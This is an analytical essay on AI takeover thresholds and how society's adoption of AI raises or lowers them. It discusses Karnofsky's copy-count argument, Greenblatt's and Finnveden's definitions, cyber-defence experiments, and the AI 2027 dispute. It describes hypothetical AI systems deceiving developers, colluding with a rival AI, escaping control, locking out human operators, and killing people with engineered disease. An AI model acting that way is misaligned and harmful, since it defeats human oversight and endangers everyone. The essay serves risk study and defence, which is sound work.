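# Rising Takeover Thresholds and the Timing of Danger in AI Forecasts

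## What a takeover threshold is and what it is measured against

A takeover threshold is the level of AI capability at which an attempt by AI systems to seize control of the world would have a specified chance of success. Researchers who study catastrophic AI risk use the idea, under various names, to ask when such an attempt could first succeed. Many compare future AI with society as it is today. But society is adopting AI too, so an attack that would overwhelm today's institutions might fail against better-equipped ones a few years later, or might succeed more easily if people have by then handed important systems to AI they cannot supervise. Forecasts of when the danger begins, how long it lasts and how much total risk builds up depend on how society's resistance changes as AI improves.

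Takeover means AI systems gaining lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Regulators more often speak of "loss of control", which is broader. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses that term for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a passive form from an active one. In the passive form, people delegate important decisions to AI, out of trust or under competitive pressure, until oversight stops being practical. In the active form, AI systems evade or oppose oversight. Most writers imagine takeover as active, but passive loss of control is also relevant, because a hostile AI would not need to seize decisions that people had already delegated to AI.

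Whether an AI would attempt a takeover depends on its aims. Uuk and colleagues call a system aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends, and misaligned if it pursues others. A misaligned system may be too weak to do much harm, and its developers may keep a stronger one in check with enough safety measures. The worry centres on frontier models, which RAND defines as those that match or exceed the most advanced models at the time of their development. A frontier model can therefore be an ordinary one two years later. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. It may take months or decades, and its speed largely determines how much society can change during it.

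### Forecasting a capability and forecasting a catastrophe

An AI takeover in a given year would require an AI with the means to succeed in the world of that year and a disposition to try, so a forecast of when AI will reach some level of skill is not enough to predict one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise treats loss of control as requiring both sufficient capabilities and a propensity to use them harmfully. In February 2026, it judged that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control.

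The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *My AI Opinions*, separates these forecasts. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then estimates how long after AGI humans would lose any plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them, putting 25% on less than three years, 50% on less than ten and 75% on less than fifty. Given the current level of corporate safety effort, he sees a 20% chance that the first AIs past that point would want to eliminate the human population, and he adds a further chance that the future goes permanently wrong in other ways. His 2034 median is therefore not a date for catastrophe, because he thinks the gap after AGI could easily last a decade and that the AIs would probably not want to kill everyone. Alexander describes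 his estimate of the gap as hand-waving, but separating the forecasts is still sound, and the wide spread of that estimate suggests how little anyone knows about the step from capability to danger.

Alexander calls the end of that gap the "point of no return". It may come before any visible takeover, as Daniel Kokotajlo argued in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The date of AI Takeover*.

*Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives three reasons. More capable systems can do more reasoning that nobody can inspect, so they are more likely to become seriously misaligned without detection. People will also use them more, with wider permissions and less checking. Finally, they are better at acquiring power if they try. Only the third reason concerns the takeover threshold in the strict sense.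 Growth in use instead changes the world in which an attempt would take place. Greenblatt also distinguishes escape from takeover. Even if an AI easily escaped a reckless company's control, it would still have to out-compete humanity, which is much harder.

Most of the available experiments measure the AI rather than the world around it. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 empirical studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, among them strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible". This grade describes the strength and direction of the evidence, and they warn against reading it as a probability. No study reached high external validity, meaning confidence that a result from an artificial test carries over to real use. The models in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier,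 so the grade is of little use for judging the systems of late 2026. Even perfect measurements of all eight properties in newer models would not show how much resistance an AI system would meet, because they are all properties of the system itself.

### Four parts of a definition

A usable takeover threshold has to state a level of capability, a chance of success, a date and a state of the world. Leave any of them out and two forecasters can agree on every fact about AI while disagreeing about whether it has crossed the line. In symbols, let W(t) stand for the world at date t: its computer security, its armed forces, its institutions, the AI systems already in use and who controls them. Then the threshold for a success chance p is

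The takeover threshold T(p, t) is the smallest capability c at which an AI that attempts a takeover in W(t), the world at time t, has a probability of at least p of succeeding.

The probability is conditional on an attempt, so the threshold carries no information about whether a given AI would make one.

A fixed threshold replaces W(t) with the world of one chosen date, usually today. A rising threshold goes up as society adopts AI and strengthens its defences. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI scoring 100 on some capability scale would have a 25% chance of taking over in the world of 2026. By 2029, defenders have used AI to harden their networks, and an AI now needs a score of 140 for the same 25% chance. A new model that scores 120 is above the threshold fixed in 2026 but below the real threshold in 2029. If society had instead spent those three years connecting poorly supervised AI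 to power grids and weapons, the real threshold might have dropped to 80, and a model scoring 90 would be dangerous even though it was below the fixed threshold.

A town behind a levee faces the same problem. Engineers can survey the levee and record how high the river must rise to flood the town, but that figure stays correct only as long as nobody changes the levee. A forecast that combines next decade's river levels with the old survey will predict the flood too early if the town has since raised the levee, and too late if it has cut a road through it.

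The chance of success, p, matters as much as the date. Nothing special happens at 25%, so an AI just under that threshold would still be extremely dangerous. Five independent attempts with a 20% chance each would give a 67% chance that at least one succeeds. Real attempts would hardly be independent, since people would respond to a failed one, but the calculation shows why being below the threshold does not make an AI safe.

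Treating capability as one number is also a simplification. Alexander expects AI skills to stay "spiky", far above human level in some respects and foolish in others, and he thinks superhuman persuasion may be the easiest way for an AI to get past the point where humans could stop it. Defending against a persuasive AI takes different measures from defending against one that excels at designing weapons, so a society could raise its threshold against one but not the other. The number of copies matters too, because a system that is harmless as a single copy may be dangerous as a hundred million. Whether it can get the computers to run that many depends partly on the world around it.

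### An early measurement against the existing world

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) made the well-known argument that AIs of only human ability could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. By "defeat", he meant that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Earlier writers, most notably Nick Bostrom, had imagined a superintelligence with overwhelming powers of invention and manipulation.

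His calculation starts from a report in which Ajeya Cotra estimates the computing power needed to create and run an AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a remote worker can. He assumes such a system arrives around 2036, takes 10^30 computing operations to train and needs 10^14 operations per second to run. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds of work, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, reserves included, and roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more efficiently, which might take their number into the billions. They could also recruit human allies, set up servers safe from shutdown and build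 or capture weapons.

Karnofsky measures the threshold against the world as it is now. He counts today's soldiers and workers, and he assumes generally that "today's cybersecurity has a lot of holes in it". In his main scenario, companies use AI throughout the economy, including in high-level decisions and perhaps in robots and military drones. But this adoption strengthens the attackers, because he starts from the premise that the AIs coordinate with one another against humanity. To the objection that many companies and governments will have AI, creating a balance of power, he replies, "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans."

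That reply holds if nearly all AIs change sides together, but the same arithmetic favors people if most AIs stay cooperative. Three hundred million hostile copies would be a terrifying force in a world with no other AI, but they would be outnumbered nine to one in a world that also ran 2.7 billion cooperative ones. Karnofsky openly set aside whether and why AIs would turn on people, so he can hardly be faulted for leaving this unsettled. He makes a strong case that human-level AI could pass a threshold measured against a society without reliable AI of its own, but his argument doesn't settle how closely the society of 2036 would resemble that one.

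A less noticed part of the essay already suggests that the threshold can move. Karnofsky considers a world that restricts human-level AI to a tiny share of its computers, and finds it in many ways more dangerous because a single escaped AI could copy itself with little competition for server space. He calls this "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks," a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman. With fewer AIs in use, the first one to escape would face a lower threshold.

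### Greenblatt's "takeover-capable AI"

Karnofsky removes society's own AI from the defence by assuming that it defects. Greenblatt, in a footnote to a later post, instead stipulates that no other actors have powerful AI. He defines an AI as "takeover-capable" if it would have a better than 25% chance of taking over under that condition. The definition includes indirect routes, so it counts an AI that escapes, builds a stronger AI under its own control and lets the stronger one take over. It also counts an AI that helps its developers grab power, or one that enters a partnership with an adversary of the United States.

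This threshold has merits. It names a probability, and because it excludes rival AI systems, the user doesn't have to guess how widely AI will have spread by the date in question. Lukas Finnveden, then a research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, objected that this exclusion makes the threshold too easy to meet. If a leading AI company or a rival state could use its current AI and go on to develop better AI, while nobody else had powerful AI, its advantage over the rest of the world would soon become enormous. One might well give it a better than 25% chance of taking over if it wanted to. On that reasoning, Finnveden wrote, "Maybe we already have TCAI", his abbreviation for takeover-capable AI. The conclusion would follow almost regardless of what current AI could do, because it depends mainly on everyone else being weak.

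Finnveden saw two ways to resist it. Perhaps existing AI is not independent enough to "assist" or "partner" with anyone, and people merely use it as a tool. Or the definition could require that the original AIs end up holding the power themselves, with or without human help. He thought the second change would clearly exclude the systems of the time, though he doubted that Greenblatt had meant this. The deeper problem would remain, because the definition would still not specify how long nobody else has powerful AI. A week is very different from twenty years, so the threshold could be almost anywhere.

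Finnveden proposed dropping the imaginary world and asking about two events in the real one. The first is the theft of a model. The test compares two cases. In one, the leading AI projects immediately acquire security good enough to protect all their future models. In the other, they acquire equally good security, but only after thieves have taken their current models. If the takeover risk is significantly lower without the theft, for example half as high or less, then a theft at this level of capability would be catastrophic. Future security has to be equally good in both cases. Otherwise the comparison would mostly measure the harm from losing later, more powerful models, or it would understate the harm from losing the current ones because thieves would probably soon get in anyway.

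The other event is the release of a power-seeking AI that nobody controls. Finnveden compares two worlds. In one, AI projects immediately gain good enough judgement never to deploy a model whose deployment would be bad for them. In the other, they gain that judgement six months later. If the delay significantly raises the risk of takeover, again by something like a factor of two, then uncontrolled power-seeking at this level is catastrophic. Developers with good judgement but no competitive aligned AI could still have to choose between deploying a dangerous model and being defeated by rivals. Finnveden did not want his definition to exclude that danger, so he specified judgement about deployment rather than skill at aligning models.

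Both tests take other people's AI into account, since they consider the world with whatever defences it has. Their weakness is that they require the risk to double. If the background risk is one in ten thousand, an event that raises it to two in ten thousand would qualify as catastrophic. But no event could double a background risk of 60%, so even a devastating theft would fail the test. A threshold based on an absolute increase, perhaps of ten percentage points, would work better in both cases.

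Greenblatt accepted that his notion was problematic and made the situation hard to reason about, but he had found alternatives like Finnveden's even harder to think with. Pressed on why existing AI did not already qualify, he offered a different definition. An AI is takeover-capable once plausible action on the institutions that people are known to control, taken within a few months, could no longer prevent a plausible takeover. An AI could qualify if it were able to take over on its own in a way that no such action would stop. A copy running secretly inside OpenAI would not be enough if outsiders could defeat it by forcing the company to tighten its security. An AI would also qualify if a group of people could use it to take over almost immediately, which would let them resist any intervention.

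Finnveden then asked which plausible interventions could keep China from a 25% chance of takeover in a world where no other country could build powerful AI. China could develop its own supply chains and put its data centres underground, so outsiders might delay it without stopping it. Greenblatt answered that he counted delay as success. He wanted to mark the point at which even aggressive intervention by many parties might come too late.

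The revised definition drops the number and uses the word "plausible" for both the intervention and the takeover, so two careful people could disagree about whether the same system meets it. But it ties the threshold to how quickly and effectively actual institutions can respond. An AI must be more capable to qualify if governments learn to detect rogue AI and cut off its computing power in days, and a less capable one qualifies if governments come to depend on it so heavily that they dare not switch it off. The threshold therefore moves, although Greenblatt adopted the definition to solve a different problem.

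### What a fixed threshold is good for

A fixed threshold is still useful for comparing models, because an evaluator has to hold the surroundings constant to know that a difference in results comes from the models. Greenblatt's guesses in the Redwood Research post do this by assuming throughout that the company makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. For AIs that would speed up AI research threefold, AIs that would speed it up tenfold, and AIs just able to automate it entirely, he assigns risks as bad as a 0.25%, a 5% and a 25% chance of takeover, respectively. (The last figure is an estimate of overall risk, including the chance that the AI is misaligned at all, and is unrelated to the 25% in his definition.) He calls the numbers very uncertain, but they are useful for showing how steeply his estimates rise, twentyfold and then fivefold, which would be impossible to see if the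 assumed precautions changed from one level to the next.

Screening is another proper use. AI developers publish safety frameworks that state in advance which abilities would oblige them to add protections. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic, which describes such a threshold as a "prespecified level of AI capability" that signals a meaningful increase in risk under the existing safeguards. One of Anthropic's examples was an AI that could do the whole job of a remote junior researcher at the company. Staff can test for that before release without predicting the state of the world's defences in two years.

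*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares several companies' rules on cyberattacks and finds that OpenAI's threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm to expect from it. The same model can therefore cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Google DeepMind's. A takeover threshold combines the two approaches because it is a level of capability defined by an outcome. Linking the capability to the outcome requires some account of the conditions into which a developer releases the model, which for takeover include all of society.

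A fixed threshold used to screen models errs on the side of caution only while the real threshold stays at or above it. If defences improve, the screen will stop some models that the world could have withstood, causing unnecessary delay. But if AI adoption has weakened society, the screen will pass models that it should have stopped. An organisation that relies on a fixed threshold therefore needs to check periodically that the world has not become easier to take over since it set the threshold.

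A fixed threshold is also a fair approximation when takeoff is very fast, as in the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, because institutions that need years to buy, test and install new systems will change little in six months. Alexander expects a milder version of this. His median time from AGI to AI that is clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields is four years, while his median time from AGI to AI actually doing half of all knowledge-work jobs is ten. So in most of the futures he considers, superhuman AI arrives while society is still adopting human-level AI. This only partly supports the approximation, because a society can become much harder to attack long before AI does half its knowledge work, if the right people, such as those who defend networks and laboratories, adopt it early. The baseline also matters. A six-month takeoff that began in 2032 would occur in a society with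 six more years of adoption behind it, so a threshold measured against the world of 2026 could be badly wrong however fast the takeoff was.

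## How adopting AI raises the threshold, and how it can lower it

The takeover threshold moves when the world around an AI changes, even if no AI gets stronger. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction between capability-modifying interventions and adaptation. Capability-modifying interventions affect what AI can do or who can get it, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or releasing it in stages. Adaptation reduces the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of availability. Climate policy has a comparable division between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world.

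They argue that society will need to adapt more because controls on capability weaken as AI gets cheaper. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Small developers are hard to supervise, and some will release models without safeguards.

### Where adaptation acts

Bernardi and colleagues trace harm from AI through five steps: development, diffusion (the capability becomes available to users), use, initial harm and impact. Capability-modifying interventions act on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the other three. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails, breaks into an arms manufacturer's files and sells them to a foreign state. The manufacturer could make its employees' contact details harder to find. They call this avoidance, because it hinders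 the harmful use. Training employees to spot such emails is defence, because it makes the break-in less likely to succeed. Planting false documents among the real ones is a remedy, because it limits the damage after a theft.

Not all of these would move a takeover threshold, which concerns the chance of success once an AI has made an attempt. Denying an AI the computers or laboratories it needs raises the threshold. A credible threat of punishment, which Bernardi and colleagues also count as avoidance, might discourage an attempt but would not make it less likely to succeed. Defence raises the threshold by blocking the early steps. Remedies help only while people can still carry them out. A plan for restarting the power grid is valuable against an AI that uses a blackout as a step towards control, but useless once the AI has lasting control.

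The framework is harder to apply where AI itself provides the defence. Giving defenders a strong model before anyone else is a decision about diffusion, but it also changes the world a hostile AI would face. Bernardi and colleagues recommend this early access, reasoning that frontier systems could find and fix flaws faster than widely available ones could exploit them.

### Ways adoption raises the threshold

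In principle, repairing software is one of the quickest ways to raise the threshold. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its strongest models to find flaws in critical software before such models are generally available. Anthropic (2026) also searches open-source software itself and publishes the results on a dashboard. By 2 November, its models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers, many without that outside check, and the maintainers had released fixes for 629, about one in eight. The company says that human review limits the pace of this work, and warns that users may not have installed the fixes.

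A harsher assessment, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by the security vendor VulnCheck, counts only the 217 fixes marked in Anthropic's public ledger. Only 15 of those had appeared since early September, while the number of findings grew by nearly 12,000. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports. But *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that outsiders can see only the open-source work. Neither count includes the repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly make to their own products.

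The public figures therefore understate the total number of repairs, but they leave little doubt that flaws are being found faster than they are fixed. Organisations that control their own systems can fix flaws faster. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks searching a test version of their cloud platform with frontier models, and found and fixed several real problems. Funding may help everyone else. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. Some of it, according to TNW (2026), will pay for automated patching and for designs that rule out whole classes of attack. Those designs could do the most to make takeover harder, because even an AI that finds flaws weaker ones missed cannot exploit a kind of flaw that no longer exists.

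AI can also watch for attacks in progress. The main reason to use it is speed. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 29 minutes for an intruder to get from one computer to a second, and 27 seconds in the fastest case observed. Its system applies fixed rules to familiar threats and uses a language model to connect weaker clues over time. The combined system saved all five protected assets from an attack whose traces were too faint for the rules, which saved none on their own. The system depends on careful data preparation, because a language model reading the raw security logs would have fallen far behind them and raised mostly false alarms.

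In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) set AI attackers against AI defenders on practice networks. An undefended network of six machines lost all six of its "flags", the markers that stand for valuable data. One AI defender on the main web server reduced the loss only to four, because the attacker found the same flaw on a second, unguarded web server. When a separate defender guarded every machine, or a single defender had full administrative access to all six, the attacker captured no flags. The same held on a network of thirty machines, which lost twenty flags when undefended.

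Some of the researchers work for security companies. The score also did not include serious disruption caused by the defence. On the larger network, the defenders stopped the attack by blocking so much traffic that no server could be reached, which a bank or hospital would probably not count as a success. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a study of contests between AI attackers and defenders, likewise found that the defence's results depended heavily on how success was defined.

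A more ambitious version of this idea would have trusted AI systems oppose a hostile one everywhere, including in investigations, markets and war. Companies can start extra copies within minutes if they have the computers, but the copies need authority to act, and their loyalty must not fail whenever the attacker's does. The practice-network results are encouraging because the strongest defender ran on the same model as the attacker and won through its access and its knowledge of the network. But that defender's machines were all under one administrator, while the defenders of a whole society would have to coordinate thousands of organisations. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) argues that exploiting existing weaknesses usually takes less coordination than defending everything.

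Physical and biological countermeasures can hinder the later stages of a takeover attempt. An AI that cannot easily kill or threaten people has to find some other way to stop them from resisting. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes several such measures in his reply to *AI 2027*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends work on the supply chains that a biological or chemical attacker would need and on recovery after an attack. AI can speed up the design of a vaccine or an air filter, but factories still have to make it and people still have to take or install it, so these defences generally come more slowly than software patches. But many of them, such as a hospital backup generator that is fuelled and maintained, keep working even if AI systems turn hostile.

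Institutions determine how much of this happens. Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it is good at repeatedly identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and measuring the effect. This cycle can be very slow. Effective measures against smoking, for example, came decades after the harm was widely understood. AI adoption could speed up the cycle by giving officials direct experience of what AI can do, but familiarity may also make them complacent. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that few people have planned for an AI that escapes control because many assume that nothing could be done. Its proposals include preparing society to survive an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, so that governments could order one if they needed to stop an AI.

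### Ways adoption lowers it

Adopting AI can also make a takeover attempt easier. When a company or government hands a critical system to an AI that turns out to be hostile, the AI no longer has to break in. Switching it off would also disrupt the service, so people may hesitate even when a delay of a few hours matters. The handover may take years, but it tends to be hard to reverse, because organisations redesign their work around the new system and dismiss the people who ran the old one. The handover's effect on the threshold depends on whether people keep another way to run the service.

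Permissions can change much faster, since an administrator can grant or withdraw them in a minute. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes them from affordances, the resources and opportunities that let an AI affect the world. An AI might have access to a social media site, which is an affordance, but no permission to publish there. The usual advice is to grant only the permissions a task requires. But on both of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' networks, with the larger model defending, the cheapest complete defence was one AI with full access to every machine, and a treacherous AI in that role would have had the same access.

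Military automation matters because it can give AI control of the force people would otherwise use to resist it. An army whose weapons obey AI commanders may fight foreign armies better but be much less able to resist its own AI. The risk depends on the exact use. Stix and colleagues contrast an AI that transcribes old documents for the military with one that helps select targets. Defense ministries usually buy weapons slowly, though fear of a faster rival can speed them up. Requiring human approval is a safeguard only if the people approving have the time and confidence to refuse. Bernardi and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's advice, so a commander with twenty seconds to decide may approve whatever the AI recommends.

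The loss of human skill takes the longest to appear. People who no longer do a job gradually forget how, and new recruits never learn. Bernardi and colleagues mention this only briefly, but they describe how it could affect oversight. If AI produces work and records too complex for people to check, institutions will use AI auditors, and then need some way to check those. The loss of skill may stay hidden for years because everything runs smoothly while the AI works. Regular practice without AI would reveal it but reduce efficiency somewhat.

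### The argument that society will make itself vulnerable

Stix and colleagues think competition will push society down this path. They define a "state of vulnerability" as one in which an AI has, or could acquire by itself, enough capability, resources and permissions to cause loss of control. Misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could then trigger that loss.

Human choices could lower the takeover threshold towards an AI's level of capability. Companies and governments give AI more access because it is profitable, because they misjudge the danger or because their rivals are doing so. An AI could also put itself in a position to take over, for example by exploiting a security flaw to obtain resources that nobody meant it to have. An AI acting by itself may already be above the threshold, or may first lower it by weakening the world around it before making an open attempt.

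Their account of the incentives is persuasive. A firm that restricts its AI's access bears all of the lost efficiency, while everyone shares the benefit of a lower takeover risk, so firms will tend to grant too much access. Commercial pressure also leads firms to fund defences, but mainly against dangers to themselves. A bank will spend heavily to stop thieves from emptying its accounts, and much less to stop its software supplier's AI from one day joining a takeover.

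Stix and colleagues go further and argue that most paths from a state of vulnerability eventually lead to loss of control, because no one can guarantee that an AI will never malfunction. This argument is theoretical. It includes no data on how fast adoption is eroding safeguards, and it sets no limit on the time available to improve defences. It also covers more than takeover, since their category of bounded loss of control includes disasters that people contain at great cost. A random malfunction might black out a continent, but an AI would probably need to pursue lasting control consistently to gain it against determined resistance. They also accept that society might hold off the danger indefinitely with monitoring, restrictions and emergency plans. Such measures would raise the threshold, so it could rise or fall even if their argument is right.

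### A power grid defended by the model that might attack it

A grid operator that uses a frontier model to guard its network seems very well protected against outsiders. Companies usually keep the computers that control physical equipment on a separate network behind a gateway, so an intruder has to get through the office network first. In tests on two networks of this type, the BlueSTAR defense system protected both physical processes and office machines. Its fixed rules would also keep working if the language model failed.

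The difficulty arises if the attacker is another copy of the defending model. Suppose an attack on the grid has a 50% chance of success with no AI defender, 10% against a loyal one and 90% if the defender changes sides. Let q be the chance that the defender changes sides, given that an attack is under way. Then

chance of success = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q.

The AI defender makes the grid safer as long as q is below 50%. If the attacker is an unrelated model, q might be 5%, which gives the attack a 14% chance of success. If the attacker is a copy of the defender, q might be 80%, and the chance rises to 74%, which is much worse than having no AI defender.

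The operator may have had good reason to think the model only 1% likely to be misaligned. But q applies when a copy of that model is already attacking, and the earlier estimate then offers little reassurance. Copies may still behave differently from one another, because thieves may have retrained one or unusual instructions may have triggered the attack. Researchers could try to estimate q for a given pair of models, and it matters more than the average skill of the defence.

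Limiting the defender to a fixed list of actions, as BlueSTAR does, would reduce the damage it could do. But the list includes isolating computers and cancelling login credentials, which a hostile defender could use to lock out the human operators. Boboila and colleagues exclude insiders and attacks on the defender from their study, so their good results are not evidence about this danger.

Another option is to use a different model for defence, which need not always be as strong as the attacker. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that a small specialised model protected as many flags as the frontier model on both of the simpler practice networks. In a harder exercise modelled on a company network, the small model did not replace compromised passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, the same as with no defence. Using an independent model may therefore mean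 accepting a less skilled defender. Rehearsing a manual restart of the grid is useful whichever model fails, if the engineers can do it without AI.

The operator's choice can thus raise the threshold for every outside model and lower it for the one inside.

### A country with AI in its offices but not its infrastructure

A country's civil servants, banks and law firms might use AI constantly while its power stations and waterworks run much as they did in 2020. Keeping AI out of the control rooms means that engineers keep their skills and no AI has authority over the equipment, but the infrastructure also misses the new defences. Its threshold may stay level while attacking AI improves, so it would give less protection every year. Corsi and colleagues note that groups with little access to AI may be unable to use it to protect themselves, which could apply to a small waterworks in a rich country.

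The two sectors are partly connected. If a utility's office network leads to its control network, an office AI assistant with broad permissions could give an attacker a foothold for reaching the control network. Security fixes can also spread between sectors. The published flaws on Anthropic's dashboard include a serious one in open62541, software that industrial machines use to exchange data. A fix for such a flaw can protect even a power station that hasn't adopted AI, but only if someone installs it, and plants that must run continuously often delay updates.

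Office use of AI also creates risks. Ministers may come to rely on AI for their briefings and for judging the advice of other AI, so a hostile system could influence the decision on whether to shut it down. A single national adoption rate would hide how the effects of adoption vary. An extra million office users might strengthen the country's defences against fraud, leave its dams as exposed as before and make its government easier to manipulate.

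### The weakest route

An AI seeking control could choose among several routes, and each would require it to overcome certain obstacles. As an approximation, the hardest necessary obstacle sets the threshold for a route, and the easiest route sets the threshold for takeover:

The easiest route is the one whose most demanding necessary step requires the least capability. T(p, t) is approximately the capability that step requires.

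Suppose an AI needs a capability score of 140 to take over through cyberattack, 160 through control of the military and 110 through persuading leaders. Doubling the difficulty of cyberattack would leave the overall threshold at 110, because persuading leaders would still be the easiest route. If a country then automated its military so carelessly that the military route required only 90, the overall threshold would fall to 90. Better defences against cyberattack would raise the overall threshold only if cyberattack were the easiest route or a necessary step in it.

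The real threshold could be lower than this formula implies, because an AI could try several routes at once or combine them. It could also be higher, because an AI might misjudge which route is easiest, and several moderately hard steps may together be harder than the hardest one alone. The practice networks show the basic problem on a small scale. Guarding one web server protected only two of the six flags because an identical server beside it was left open.

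*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly concludes that, for catastrophes in general, the barriers that matter depend on the route. Whether adoption raises or lowers the threshold therefore has to be tested for each route, and the evidence is much better for some than for others. Researchers can run a cyberattack hundreds of times on a practice network, but they cannot rerun a government's growing dependence on AI advice, and a military exercise reveals little about how commanders would behave after ten years of trusting AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts to build resilience to AI "uneven and largely untested". Good results in network defence cannot establish that the overall threshold has risen while the routes through persuasion and delegated power remain largely unmeasured.

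## Does the rest of the world stand still? The dispute over AI 2027

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published the scenario *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander and several colleagues. In its "race" ending, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, wrongly believes it has aligned its AI, and the US government comes to trust the AI too. The AI makes a deal with the equally misaligned AI of DeepCent, a Chinese rival, and their joint successor, Consensus-1, gains control of the world. For some months it fills the land around people with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030, it kills almost everyone with engineered diseases that have spread unnoticed, and drones hunt down the survivors.

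*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) accepts the scenario's pace for the sake of argument but disputes its last step, the takeover. In the scenario, the leading AI has almost unlimited economic and destructive power by 2030, while everyone else's ability to resist has hardly changed. Yet the scenario's own infographic shows cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, even in the pessimistic ending. Buterin argues that such technology would strengthen the defenders too, so the takeover would not be assured. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters. In effect, he argues that the scenario compares an AI of 2030 with the takeover threshold of 2025.

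Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, sees no contradiction. He describes a 2028 that the scenario left unstated, in which the leading companies absorb, partner with or crush their competitors. Remarkable new technologies still appear, but nearly all come from the misaligned AIs of OpenBrain and DeepCent, and humanity has no second-strongest AI on its side. He therefore grants that the world changes enormously by 2030 but disputes that people would control the changes.

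### Could better defences stop the pandemic?

Buterin's most detailed example is the pandemic. He estimates that cleaner air, through filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light, could cut the transmission of airborne disease by a factor of 4. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected could cut it by another 3, and even a crude boost to the immune defences of the airways by 1.5. Together, that makes

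4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

He puts the total reduction at 10 to 20 times, perhaps more, and thinks this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, including measles. One person with measles is usually estimated to infect about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. An 18-fold reduction would lower that to between 0.67 and 1, so an outbreak would shrink or at worst hold steady. A tenfold reduction, the low end of his range, would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, and measles would still spread.

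Coverage matters just as much. Suppose that a share f of transmission would happen in places where all three measures are in force, and that the rest is unaffected. If one case would otherwise cause R₀ new ones, it now causes

R = R₀ × [(1 − f) + f/18].

With R₀ at 15 and 90% coverage, each case still causes 2.25 more. Stopping such a disease would take about 99% coverage, whereas one with an R₀ of 3 would need only about 71%. Buterin's figures are therefore plausible for what the equipment might do, but they depend on installing it almost everywhere. He admits that many of his countermeasures look unrealistic on a short schedule in today's world, but replies that the scenario is set in a different one.

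The attack in *AI 2027* also relies on secrecy, but Buterin expects widespread genetic sequencing of the environment to reveal an unfamiliar pathogen early. A biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous, and he doesn't claim that people would win outright. His figures also don't cover tiny killer drones or "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. But he thinks a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position and has much to lose.

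Kokotajlo agreed that careful preparation could foil any particular attack, provided a rival, friendly superintelligence did the preparing. He also suspected that real events would be messier than the story, which his team had kept simple partly to save words. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski was less impressed by the exercise, arguing that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any people can think of. Taken alone, that argument would justify dismissing any evidence about defence, but it is a fair reminder that blocking the biological route leaves the others open.

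### Three conditions for a successful defence

Buterin names three conditions for such defences to protect whole societies. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, and Consensus-1 must not control all of them. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack every country's defences and disable them at once. It must also not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

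Buterin thinks local control of physical security is uncertain, because governments might all come to depend on one supplier or might choose open-source and locally developed systems. Kokotajlo replied that meeting the three conditions might prevent a sudden, total victory but would not stop Consensus-1 from winning a war. France could have a power grid that no superintelligence can hack and still face an army of robots and drones from the factories of both the United States and China. This is a serious gap in Buterin's argument, because an AI can gain lasting control without a clean first strike.

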